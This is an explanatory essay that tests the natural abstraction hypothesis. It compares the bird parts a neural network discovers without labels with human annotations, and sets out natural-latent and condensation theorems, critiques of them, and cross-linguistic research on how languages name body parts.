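# Model-discovered parts and human part taxonomies as evidence on natural abstractions

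## What is being compared, and why would a match matter?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has low-dimensional summaries which many kinds of mind, including human minds, converge on as concepts. One way to check it is to extract the units into which a trained neural network divides images or text and compare them with the parts and categories that people use for the same material. Much of the evidence comes from computer vision and linguistics, where researchers made such comparisons for practical reasons, often without the hypothesis in mind.

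In *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) trained a network to divide photographed birds into four regions without telling it which regions to find. Training penalized the network when a region's content was too mixed, when region 3, for example, looked different from region 3 in other photographs, when colour varied a lot within a region, and when the regions failed to follow the bird after the researchers warped the picture. The result is a part decomposition, which here means any division of an object, image or sentence into pieces, whoever or whatever makes it.

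A human part taxonomy is a set of named parts or categories fixed by people. The one used here comes with the photographs, from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), which contains 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. Five online workers marked 15 body parts in each picture, and the median of their clicks became each part's official location. *PARTICLE* (2023), a later paper on telling bird species apart, merges left and right parts, leaving twelve: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, eye, leg, wing, nape, tail and throat.

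The workers clicked points and drew no outlines, so we cannot measure how much the network's wing region overlaps a human-drawn one. Choudhury and colleagues instead checked which region each click fell in. If wing clicks land in one region in nearly every photograph, and tail clicks land in another, the two groupings largely agree, even though one has four groups and the other fifteen. Two standard scores, normalized mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI), measure this agreement.

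The network had no part labels, but it was given the outline of each bird, and it measured similarity using a second network already trained to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection, into human categories. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some of its pictures also appear in ImageNet. Some human knowledge could therefore have influenced the result, but it does not seem to explain much of it. When Choudhury and colleagues instead used networks trained without any labels and outlines estimated by machine, NMI on the bird itself fell only from 46.0 to 42.7 out of 100.

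### Finding units in a network's activations

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned during training, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers on. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. These change with each input, while the weights stay fixed after training. In a typical image network, a layer's activations form a coarse grid over the picture, with a vector (a list of perhaps several hundred numbers) at each position. A language model has one such vector per layer for each word or piece of a word.

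A single neuron, which is one number in the vector, sometimes corresponds to one concept, but often it doesn't. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an overview from December 2021, describes a neuron that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and spiders' legs. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons at once. Extracting recurring units from activations in this way, without labels, is called unsupervised concept discovery, and most work on it uses clustering, matrix factorization or sparse autoencoders.

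Clustering sorts the vectors into groups. In the common version, k-means, the researcher picks a number of groups K, and the algorithm places K centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. When k-means is applied to the vectors from inside a bird's outline, the groups are candidate parts. Choudhury and colleagues ran into a known weakness of the method, which is that k-means sometimes treats the boundary between two parts as a part of its own, because each vector summarizes a patch of the picture and some patches straddle both parts. Xia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints*, add that a few unusual vectors can form a separate part that makes little sense.

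Non-negative matrix factorization lets a position belong to several units at once. The vectors form a table A, with one row per image position and one column per neuron. The algorithm looks for two smaller tables, H and W, with no negative entries, whose product HW is as close as possible to A. Each of the K rows of W is a pattern of activation, and H records how much of each pattern is present at each position, so a column of H can be laid over the picture as a heat map. Because the patterns add together and cannot cancel, they tend to be pieces a person can recognize. Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk applied the method to image networks in 2018. According to Xia and colleagues, more recent systems built to find parts mostly train by reconstructing the picture from its parts. Factorization is still a simple way to examine what a network has already learned.

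A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Given a vector x, it computes a strength for every entry, f = ReLU(Ex + b), where E and b are learned and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. It then rebuilds the vector as x′ = Df + c, where the columns of D are the dictionary entries. Training minimizes the squared error between x and x′ plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. (Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the few largest strengths.) The dictionary often has tens of thousands of entries, usually many more than the vector has numbers. Each entry is called a feature, and researchers usually interpret it by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The names therefore depend on human judgment, and a feature may also respond, more weakly,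 to things its name leaves out.

All of these methods require someone to choose how many units to look for. Choudhury and colleagues set this number, K, to 4 for birds, while *PARTICLE*, which clusters activations for the same birds, uses 25. The birds themselves don't determine either number. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is up to the user, who can divide a person into head, torso, arms and legs, or go on to hands and fingers. When a discovered decomposition matches a human one, the match may be partly due to the choice of K.

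### The hypothesis

John Wentworth set out the claim in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from April 6, 2021. In his account, an abstraction keeps the information about a system that matters far away. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but predicting what the rest of the gearbox will do requires only one number, the gear's angle. Noise wipes out the remaining detail before it can affect anything distant. More formally, a summary of a system is a good abstraction if, once we know the summary, the system's other details don't help us predict distant parts of the world. "Distant" can also mean far away in time. For gas in a sealed, insulated box, the total energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same, while chaos soon destroys all other information about where each molecule was.

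*Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* then splits the hypothesis into three claims:

1. Abstractability. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself.
2. Human compatibility. These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence. A wide variety of cognitive architectures, meaning minds and learning systems of different designs, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

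The second claim is strong. In Wentworth's opening statement, the summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans", and "exactly" leaves little room for a summary that matters in the world but corresponds to no human concept. Convergence is a looser claim because it requires only approximate agreement. It is also the claim Wentworth most hoped to support with theorems. Later work has sought those theorems through natural latents, which are hidden variables that can be recovered from small portions of the data.

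People who supervise an AI system have to use their own concepts to state goals and interpret the system's internals. This is manageable if the system relies on much the same concepts, but if it relies on concepts that people lack, a supervisor could look at the right unit and still not know what it represents.

### Which comparison tests which claim

Abstractability is a claim about the world, regardless of what minds are in it, so comparing two sets of concepts does not test it directly. Wentworth proposed testing it with detailed physical simulations, by working out what information survives at a distance and how many dimensions that information has.

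Comparing one model with another tests convergence. If two networks with different designs and training arrive at the same units, that is some evidence that the units reflect real structure and not a quirk of either network. It is little evidence about human concepts, since two networks could agree on a unit that no person would recognize. The networks may also agree because they learned from similar data, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the units are real. *An Ontology of Representations* makes a version of this objection, arguing that current models converge on the human-scale world as human instruments and theories have already filtered it.

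Comparing a model with human labels, as in the bird case, tests convergence and human compatibility together. A match supports both, at least for the concept in question. A mismatch is harder to interpret. If the network's regions cut across the wing, "wing" may be a natural summary that the network missed, which would count against convergence. Or the network may have found a natural summary while people divide birds in some other way, which would count against human compatibility. The labels may also be at fault. The December 2021 overview points out that definitions are usually poor stand-ins for the concepts behind them, and the same goes for annotations. A click on the nape records where workers put the nape after being given a list that included it, so it doesn't show whether they would have divided the bird that way unprompted.

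The method can also produce a match or a mismatch. Choudhury and colleagues observe that the principles built into a part-finding system determine what sort of parts it will find. They chose similarity of content and colour. A system could instead use motion, following the Gestalt principle that things that move together belong together. It would then be more likely to keep a wing whole even where its colour changes halfway along. A system that prefers evenly coloured regions will do well where human parts are evenly coloured. Clothes often have evenly coloured parts, and Choudhury and colleagues found that the colour penalty helped more with fashion photographs than with birds.

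### One set of abstractions, or several

How much a mismatch counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis depends on how strongly one reads the hypothesis, a distinction the December 2021 overview credits to John Maxwell. On the strong reading, which Maxwell called the unique abstraction hypothesis, there is one definitive set of natural abstractions, and humans and AI systems should both arrive at it. On the weak reading, the useful abstraction hypothesis, only a limited number of abstractions are good for prediction, and different minds may use different ones. An AI system that learns a wide enough range of abstractions would still have a good chance of learning the ones humans use.

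The overview gives the example of Polynesian and modern sailors, who have a hard time following each other's navigational concepts even though both groups reached their islands. This is a difficulty for the strong reading, since two human cultures differ far less than a human and a neural network do. A defender can reply that some cultures settled on unnatural concepts by historical accident. The difference is easier to explain on the weak reading, because the sea and sky allow several workable schemes, and each culture's tools led it to one of them.

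The strong and weak readings differ on regions that cut across human parts. If a network puts a bird's crown, forehead, beak and throat into a single region, its division is coarser than the annotators' but compatible with it, and people already call that region the "head". Both readings are consistent with this. But no amount of merging or splitting turns a region made up of half the wing and half the tail into a human part. Under the strong reading, either the network or the people must have made an error. The weak reading allows the region to be part of one more useful scheme, but only if the stock of schemes stays limited. If every odd region counted as another scheme, the weak reading would predict nothing.

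According to the overview, AI systems can be expected to develop human-like abstractions only where they start from similar knowledge. This condition applies to both readings and seems reasonable, but it also lets a defender of natural abstractions attribute almost any mismatch to a difference in knowledge. It therefore matters whether a study controls what its models learned from.

### Parts and kinds

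A wing is part of a bird, and a sparrow is a kind of bird. Both relations organize human concepts, and they are easy to confuse because both can be drawn as a tree with "bird" at the top. Whatever is true of all birds is true of sparrows, so if all birds have feathers, sparrows do too. Parts don't inherit properties in this way; for example, wings don't lay eggs even though birds do.

Choudhury and colleagues concede that there is no generally accepted definition of a part. They borrow a distinction from the psychologist James Gibson, for whom an object is detachable, meaning that one could in principle pick it up and move it. A part cannot be removed without breaking the object, and most objects of the same category have it.

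The bird dataset records both parts and kinds. Wah and colleagues marked 15 parts and also classified every species by genus, family and order. The same network could do well on one and badly on the other, because the evidence for each lies in a different place. Parts appear as regions that recur within pictures, so researchers look for them by grouping image positions. They look for kinds by grouping whole pictures, or the words that name the kinds. A sparse autoencoder may return features for both in one dictionary, along with mixtures, such as a feature for finch beaks only.

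Wentworth's examples do not distinguish parts from kinds. A gear is part of a gearbox, while "tree" and "car" are kinds, so the hypothesis should hold for both. But evidence that it holds for one does not show that it holds for the other. For example, a network that sorts sparrows from finches as an ornithologist would may have no unit that represents a wing.

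## When does theory guarantee that one mind's concepts can be translated into another's?

Two models of the world can make exactly the same predictions while working quite differently inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. This is one obstacle to proving convergence, because good predictions alone don't show that two minds share concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask which concepts a mind could choose so that any other mind that predicts equally well could express them.

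Their setting has two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to what they might observe. The observations come in at least two pieces, X₁ and X₂, such as two patches of a photograph or one place at two different times. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of values. To explain the observations, each uses a hidden variable, or latent, such as the bias of a die when they can see only its rolls. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he chooses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

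Both latents have to account for all of the dependence between the two pieces. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Once we know the latent Λ, seeing one piece doesn't help us predict the other. For example, a run of sixes makes another six more likely if we don't know the die's bias, but once we know the bias, earlier rolls don't help us predict the next one.

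The other condition is redundancy, which means that each piece is enough on its own to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Real cases rarely satisfy this condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with the conditional entropy H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing X₁. Entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. Approximate redundancy requires both H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) to be at most a small number ε.

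A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both conditions. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. We can estimate it from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about the molecules in a distant one.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. To see why a natural latent is enough, suppose we know the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so anything we compute from X₁ is independent of anything we compute from X₂. But by redundancy, we can compute Alice's latent from either piece and get the same answer. Her latent is therefore independent of itself, which is possible only if its value is fixed. So the value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

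This half of the argument uses only the redundancy of Alice's latent. Bob's latent determines any quantity that can be read off each piece, even one that explains only part of how the pieces are related.

For the other half, Bob may use X₁ itself as his latent, because once we know X₁, seeing it again doesn't help us predict X₂. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have used X₂, so Alice's latent must also be a function of X₂, which is what redundancy means. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, and the two differ only in how they label the same information.

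The result survives small errors. Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains after seeing one piece, and let ε_med be the information that the pieces still carry about each other once we know Bob's latent. Then

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's result, mostly because the coin might be nearly fair. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so by the bound, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

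### One bit of plumage

Suppose half the birds in a collection are dark and half are light. Each patch of a photograph shows the bird's colour correctly 99% of the time, and the errors (a shadow here, some glare there) are independent. We start with one bit of uncertainty about the colour. After seeing one patch we have

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits

If the patches have nothing else in common, colour also mediates between them exactly, which makes it an approximate natural latent. If Bob's latent fully explains how two patches are related, it leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the colour, even if he has never thought of birds as dark or light.

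Wentworth and Lorell point out that grouping observations usually gives a much tighter bound. If X₁ is a group of three patches and X₂ is another three, the uncertainty left after seeing one group falls to about 0.0024 bits, and the bound falls to about 0.005.

Suppose half the birds also have a scar on the bill that shows up in only one patch. Each of the other patches leaves a full bit of uncertainty about the scar, so the scar fails redundancy. Alice could still use colour and scar together as her latent, because the pair mediates. But colour alone mediates just as well, so Bob could use only colour, and then nobody could tell from his latent whether a bird has a scar. Bob may still know that half of all bills have scars, but he treats the scar as a detail of one patch.

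### Would "wing" qualify?

A latent has to be a quantity that can vary, and it isn't obvious which quantity "wing" refers to. Nearly every bird has wings, so "has a wing" is almost constant among pictures of birds. It therefore satisfies the redundancy condition trivially, and Bob learns almost nothing from its translation.

The wing's pose, folded or spread, is a better candidate. A patch of flight feathers may show which it is, but a patch of foot usually won't, so the pose fails the redundancy condition over the whole bird. It would come much closer to meeting the condition if we used only patches on the wing, but then we would need to know where the wing is, which a part decomposition was supposed to tell us. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on some way of breaking their observations into X₁ and X₂. Their theorem covers the quantities that the pieces share,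 not how to choose the pieces.

We could also compare observations across time. Wentworth and Lorell describe processes in which some features persist while everything else gets scrambled, and they expect the persistent features to form a natural latent between the early state and the late one. If X₁ and X₂ are photographs of the same bird taken a week apart, we can roughly recover the length of its wing relative to its body from each, so Bob's latent has to determine it. The same is true of wing length plus bill length, which nobody has a word for. So some properties of wings can plausibly pass the test, but passing it doesn't single out the wing as a unit.

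### From the theorem to a trained network

The theorem applies to agents that make the same predictions about the observations. Its error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about X₁ and X₂. Many of the vision networks in which researchers look for parts output a category or a list of numbers instead of predicting patches. A network that does generate pictures may still make different predictions than a birdwatcher who has seen wings fold and unfold. But Alice and Bob only have to agree about X₁ and X₂, so a person and a model could satisfy the condition for some narrow set of observations.

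There may also be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if the pieces are independent apart from some deterministic constraint, such as two chunks of gas having the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting cases to be approximate, but they don't prove that ordinary human concepts are among them. They mention that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. This is decent evidence that humans share a stock of candidate concepts, but weaker evidence about other minds, since babies and their parents have the same kind of brain.

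The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a network will use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that many systems will. A natural latent carries the least information of any variable that mediates between the pieces, which suits a system that has to make its predictions through a channel with limited capacity. It also carries the most information of any variable recoverable from every piece, which suits a system that can't rely on any single input. Trained networks plausibly face both pressures, which is a reason to check whether they use natural latents but falls well short of proving that they do.

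### The 2023 critique and Wentworth's replies

In March 2023, Leon Lang and two co-authors published *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's research. The translation theorem did not yet exist in its 2025 form, and the best-developed result was the telephone theorem. According to this theorem, when information passes along a chain of variables, the information each variable still carries about the first one stabilizes as the chain gets longer. Wentworth had sketched a proof, and Lang and his co-authors supplied a full one. They thought the subject was important and agreed with much of Wentworth's outlook, but they did not think the theorems supported as much as he had claimed.

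One of their objections was that the results ignore how a mind encodes its information. Their example was a one-way permutation, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. Information theory treats the scrambled message as equivalent to the original because it contains all the same information, but nobody can read it in practice. People who hope that an AI system will share our concepts mean that translation will be reasonably easy. Wentworth agreed completely and replied that encoding had become his main line of work. I still consider this the most serious gap for anyone studying real networks, and the 2025 theorem doesn't close it.

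 Alice's latent may be a function of Bob's even though the function would take longer than the age of the universe to compute.

The critics also objected that the definitions depend on how we choose the variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always either both to the left of zero or both to the right. If we describe them by their two positions, we can tell the side from either position, so the side is redundant. If we describe them by their midpoint and the distance between them, we can tell the side only from the midpoint, and the redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, so there is a strongly preferred way to divide the world, into neighbouring regions of space and time, and that how we describe the contents of each region then makes no difference. The critics were not persuaded, because a centre of mass is a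 reasonable variable even though it combines particles that may be far apart. For photographs, Wentworth's reply favours patches over stranger ways of dividing the image, but it doesn't settle how large the patches should be or which ones to group.

Another complaint was that the theorems described infinite limits, while useful abstractions operate at finite distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed with this too, and added that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem partly addresses this, since it applies to as few as two observations and has explicit error terms.

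The critics then listed claims that had no theorem behind them:

- No result showed that training or evolution leads different minds to the same abstractions.
- No result showed that natural abstractions are discrete. A gear's speed and its temperature are both redundant, but so is any weighted sum of the two, and the mathematics did not favour the pure quantities over the mixtures.
- No result showed that the summaries are low-dimensional.

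The last of these matters for abstractability, which requires small summaries. The telephone theorem holds even for a chain that passes everything along intact, where the summary is as large as the original. Wentworth had written that abstractability was now "basically proven", though he noted that he had not yet dealt with dimension. He then conceded that he had been overexcited and had claimed too much. Based on intuitions from physics, he had treated deterministic constraints as if they implied low dimensionality, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

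The critics wanted more precision and more engagement with earlier research. Some of the informal mathematics was wrong. Wentworth told them that one proof he had been relying on was incorrect, and that he thought the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false. He defended working from sketches, arguing that there is little point in formalizing a setting that may turn out to be the wrong one.

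The critics also worried that nearly two years had passed without a major experiment, although Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical. He had run some small experiments. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells, basically failed, while a local version worked quite well in a network that generates images. Wentworth replied that he ran experiments to find the right theory, and that it was hardest to know what an experiment was measuring when it concerned the details he was still unsure of. That is a fair account of early research, but it means that the theory had produced little evidence of its own about whether models and people share concepts. In a later retrospective, one of the critics stood by the objections and regretted not making clearer how much more optimistic Wentworth's writing was than their own view.

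### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also concerns when two minds must end up with equivalent latents, but it starts from how a mind organizes what it knows. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory with an information desk. The clerks answer questions from notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Material that two answers rely on should therefore have its own notebook with both tags, because otherwise the clerk will sometimes fetch it twice.

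Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, gives a small example. A coin flip picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic (cat or dog, hammer or saw). Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about two words needs 4 bits, although the pair contains only 3 bits of information. If the topic is stored once, with a tag for all three words, and one bit is added for each word, the same question needs only 3 bits. The topic is also an exact natural latent, since every word reveals it and the words are independent once we know it. Unlike the natural latent, condensation also keeps the one-word bits and records which word each belongs to.

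Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organizing the same observations contain approximately equivalent latents. Gillen and Chiang (2026) show in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of this result, in which a single latent covers all the observations. Condensation allows many latents, each attached to its own subset of the observations, but the guarantee for each one is looser, because to recover a latent from the other mind's scheme we may need both its counterpart and the broader latents above it.

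Both minds must still start from the same variables, and Demski notes that the theory ignores how much computation is required and that a nearly perfect organization doesn't always exist. No one has shown that real networks satisfy the theorem. Kirchner used Eisenstat's score to compare ways of extracting features from small language models. Sparse autoencoders scored better than a standard statistical method on the openings of children's stories but worse on a task about repeated words. Kirchner did not test whether two high-scoring sets of features contain the same concepts, which the theorem predicts.

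Condensation suits parts better than a single natural latent does, because one latent can cover the whole bird and another only the patches that show the wing. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) discusses the similar case of a tree and its branches. The cleanest version of the agreement theorem requires that the tree's overall shape be recoverable from any large enough sample of patches, including a sample that misses a particular branch. This is reasonable for a twig but fails for a large limb, because we can't tell the tree's shape without looking at the limb. A spread wing is more like the limb, since it can take up much of the bird's outline. More generally, according to the same survey, the colours at different points of a visual scene probably don't allow this kind of nearly perfect condensation at all.

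## Do people agree among themselves on what the parts are?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies once Alice and Bob agree on how to break up what they observe. When we score a network against a list of human parts, we likewise assume that people agree on what the parts are. They do to some extent, but much more about some parts than others.

### Creases, simple volumes and uses

In *Parts of Recognition* (1984), Donald Hoffman and Whitman Richards proposed a geometric rule for how human vision divides shapes into parts. When one solid object pokes into another, like a carrot into a snowball, their surfaces almost always meet in an inward crease. Hoffman and Richards argued that human vision therefore treats such creases as boundaries between parts. On a flat outline, the boundaries pass through the points where dents are sharpest. If we count the curvature of bulges as positive and that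 of dents as negative, these points are the local minima of negative curvature. On a solid object, we apply the same test along the lines that follow the directions in which the surface bends most and least.

The rule can be applied without knowing what the object is. On a bird, it would separate the beak from the head and the legs from the belly. But it gives no reason to separate the crown from the forehead, or the breast from the belly, because no crease divides either pair. The Caltech bird dataset lists the crown, forehead, breast and belly as separate parts.

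Irving Biederman's *Recognition-by-Components* (1987) also divides objects at concave places, and proposes that people match each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, such as a brick, a cone or a curved cylinder. The volumes differ in properties that usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. The same two volumes can form different objects, as when a cylinder and a curved handle make a mug if the handle is on the side and a bucket if it goes over the top.

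Neither theory covers what parts are for. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, point out that many part names refer to both a shape and a use. A seat is a flat, horizontal surface at a certain height, and it is also where someone sits. They add that researchers had tested the geometric accounts on artificial shapes, which usually have no use. Since shape and use tend to coincide in real objects, it is hard to tell which one leads people to divide an object where they do. This matters for comparisons with networks, because training on photographs gives a network access to the creases in objects but no experience of using those objects.

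### Parts and the basic level

Tversky and Hemenway wanted to explain why people prefer to name things at a middle level of generality, which psychologists call the basic level. For example, we normally say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair". For manufactured objects and fruit, they reanalysed attribute lists that Eleanor Rosch's group had collected in the 1970s. Rosch's group had given people 90 seconds to write down a category's attributes, then dropped any attribute that fewer than a third of them listed. Seven judges had then removed attributes that weren't true of the whole category and added others from the list that were. Tversky and Hemenway sorted the attributes into parts and non-parts, and did the same with similar lists for plants and animals. The table gives the percentage of attributes that were parts.

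| | General (furniture, animal) | Basic (chair, bird) | Specific (kitchen chair, sparrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, as listed | 38 | 66 | 58 |
| Objects, after judging | 20 | 64 | 60 |
| Living things, as listed | 25 | 70 | 46 |
| Living things, after judging | 40 | 52 | 38 |

Parts also distinguish basic categories from each other. Among 20 kinds of animal, such as bird, fish and frog, the median part belonged to 2.5 kinds and the median non-part attribute to 4. The pattern reversed among ten kinds of bird, where the median part belonged to all ten and the median non-part attribute to only two. Because birds share so many parts, one list of 15 parts can serve for 200 bird species, and a network could learn the parts perfectly without being able to tell a sparrow from a robin.

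Tversky and Hemenway had students list the parts of various objects, then asked 15 students to rate how good each part was on a seven-point scale. They measured consensus with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all raters agree perfectly and near 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from 0.21 for the parts of a truck to 0.66 for those of a saw or a lettuce. Nine of the twelve correlations were below 0.4, which is modest for students at a single university who had all seen the same examples of good and bad parts, though Tversky and Hemenway called the correlations good. But the test was hard, because the list contained only parts that at least two people had named, which left few obviously bad parts to agree on. People can also disagree about whether a radio is a good part of a car while agreeing about where the radio ends.

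### How the question changes the answer

People don't list every part they know of. Tversky and Hemenway found that people mention a trunk when describing a tree but tend to leave it out when describing a pine, although they agree, if asked, that pines have trunks. They propose that people describe a thing by contrasting it with related things. A trunk distinguishes a tree from a bush or grass, but needles are more useful for distinguishing a pine from other trees.

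In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) ran a larger study of how people choose parts. They wrote programs that generated 2,000 objects of eight types, including vehicles, furniture, bridges and castles, out of simple shapes or blocks. Each of 465 people saw objects of one type and wrote step-by-step instructions for drawing or building ten of them. People's vocabulary changed with the type of object, even though they could have described everything in terms of lines, circles and blocks. For example, they might call a circle a knob on a dresser and a wheel on a truck.

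Wong and colleagues then asked what determines the size of the parts that people name. For each type of object they built four libraries of concepts, starting with the basic shapes and adding larger and larger assemblies. They scored each library by

C = (number of concepts in the library) + (average length of an object's description)

Suppose there are ten dressers, each with four drawers, arranged differently in each dresser, and each drawer consists of four lines and a circle. We can compare libraries by adding the number of concepts in the library to the number of words needed to describe one dresser, ignoring the instructions about where things go. A lower total is better. A library with only "line" and "circle" has a total of 2 + 20 = 22. Adding "drawer" reduces it to 3 + 4 = 7. If we also add a concept for each of the ten arrangements, every description shrinks to one word, but the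 library grows to 13 concepts and the total rises to 13 + 1 = 14.

For most of the eight types, the libraries with the lowest total scores also best predicted people's words, and they tended to contain parts of intermediate size, such as wheels and windows. The best size depends on the whole collection as well as the object being described. If all ten dressers had the same arrangement, a concept for the whole arrangement would be worth adding, with a total score of only 4 + 1 = 5. Two minds that use the same principle may therefore name different parts if they have seen different dressers.

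Wong and colleagues took the candidate parts from the programs that generated the objects. They could therefore measure which level of the programs' part hierarchy people prefer, but not whether people would divide the objects in ways that don't fit it. They also gave everyone the same kind of task. They suggest that coarser descriptions might be enough for people who only had to pick an object out from a few others, but they left that experiment for later.

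### The same body in a thousand languages

The human body is a good test of whether people share a taxonomy of parts, because everyone has one and every language has words for its parts. In *Hand and Arm*, a chapter of the World Atlas of Language Structures, the linguist Cecil Brown compared 617 languages and found that 228 have a single word for both the hand and the arm, such as Czech *ruka*. In *Finger and Hand*, he found that fewer languages, 72 out of 593, have a single word for both the finger and the hand. Many of the others form "finger" from "hand", as in Choctaw, where the word for finger literally means "son of hand". Brown found no language that forms "hand" from "finger".

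Tjuka, Forkel and List (2024), in *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies*, searched word lists from 1,028 language varieties for pairs of body parts that share a word. They found 110 of the 630 possible pairs among 36 parts. The most common by far were foot and leg, which share a word in 322 varieties from 57 language families, and hand and arm, which share one in 255 varieties from 37 families. In all 20 families they compared, neighbouring parts accounted for the largest share of the pairs. Stranger pairs include elbow and heel, which share a word in some Atlantic-Congo languages, and head and knee, which are both *kumu* in Manep, a language of New Guinea. Most of the 110 pairs occur in only one or two families.

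Tjuka and colleagues also measured how similarly different language families group the parts, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average was 0.30 for body parts, 0.16 for emotions and 0.14 for colours, so language families agree most about the body, but still far from completely. These numbers are rough because the families are unevenly represented and most parts share a word with few or no others.

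A more basic problem with word lists is that they don't record where a part begins and ends. Enfield, Majid and Van Staden (2006), in *Cross-linguistic categorisation of the body*, criticised earlier research for relying on dictionaries and similar sources. A better method is to give people a drawing of a body and ask them to colour in whatever a word refers to. Indonesian shows how much difference this can make. Brown classifies it as separating the hand from the arm, with *tangan* for the hand and forearm and *lengan* for the arm. But in *Carving the body at its joints*, Devylder and colleagues (2020) had 30 people from Jakarta colour in the words, and *tangan* covered the whole limb, while *lengan* covered a portion that stopped around the wrist.

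*Can nomenclature for the body be explained by embodiment theories?* (Majid and Van Staden, 2015) used the same method to compare Dutch, Japanese and Indonesian, and found that even basic terms have different boundaries. When asked to colour in the *arm*, Dutch speakers included the hand, but only one Japanese speaker did so for *ude*, the nearest Japanese equivalent. Majid and Van Staden concluded that visible discontinuities can't by themselves explain how languages divide the body, although the way people represent the body's structure limits the options.

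Huisman, van Hout and Majid (2021), in *Patterns of semantic variation differ across body parts*, looked for differences in what body-part words cover within one language family, Japonic. Speakers coloured in almost exactly the same areas for the eyes, nose, ears and mouth, which have clear edges, but agreed less about the forehead and cheek, which don't. The Okinawan word for the cheek covers a smaller area than the words for it elsewhere in the family, and most speakers in the Yaeyama islands had no separate word for the cheek and used their word for the face. In several of these languages, people asked to colour in the "head" generally left out the face.

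Even a single language can contain two systems for dividing the body into parts. Majid's *Comparing Lexicons Cross-Linguistically* describes Purépecha, a language of Mexico that has ordinary nouns for body parts and also a set of suffixes that indicate location. One suffix covers the nose and forehead together, a grouping that the nouns don't make. The same speakers therefore divide the face differently depending on which grammatical construction they use.

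### Does variation refute natural abstractions?

These findings strengthen the objection based on Polynesian and modern sailors, because here everyone is dividing up the same thing. If Czech and English speakers can't agree on whether the hand is a separate part, we should hardly expect the parts a neural network finds to match those of either group.

Wentworth answers this kind of objection by arguing that minds draw on a shared, discrete set of abstractions. People's needs and experience determine which abstractions they use, but not which are available. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and other people may distinguish many types, but no two groups have concepts of snow that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. For the body, this means that languages may divide the same structure at different resolutions, with some having a word for the limb and others having words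 for its segments.

The arm is a good test of this because it has two obvious dividing points, the elbow and the wrist. Jahai, a language of the Malay Peninsula, has separate words for the upper arm, forearm and hand, according to Devylder and colleagues. *'Hand' and 'arm'*, a chapter of an online atlas of pidgin and creole languages, discusses Gurindji, an Australian language that has one word for the upper arm and another for the forearm and hand together.

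| Language | Upper arm | Forearm | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | ruka | ruka | ruka |
| English | arm | arm | hand |
| Gurindji | murlku | wartan | wartan |
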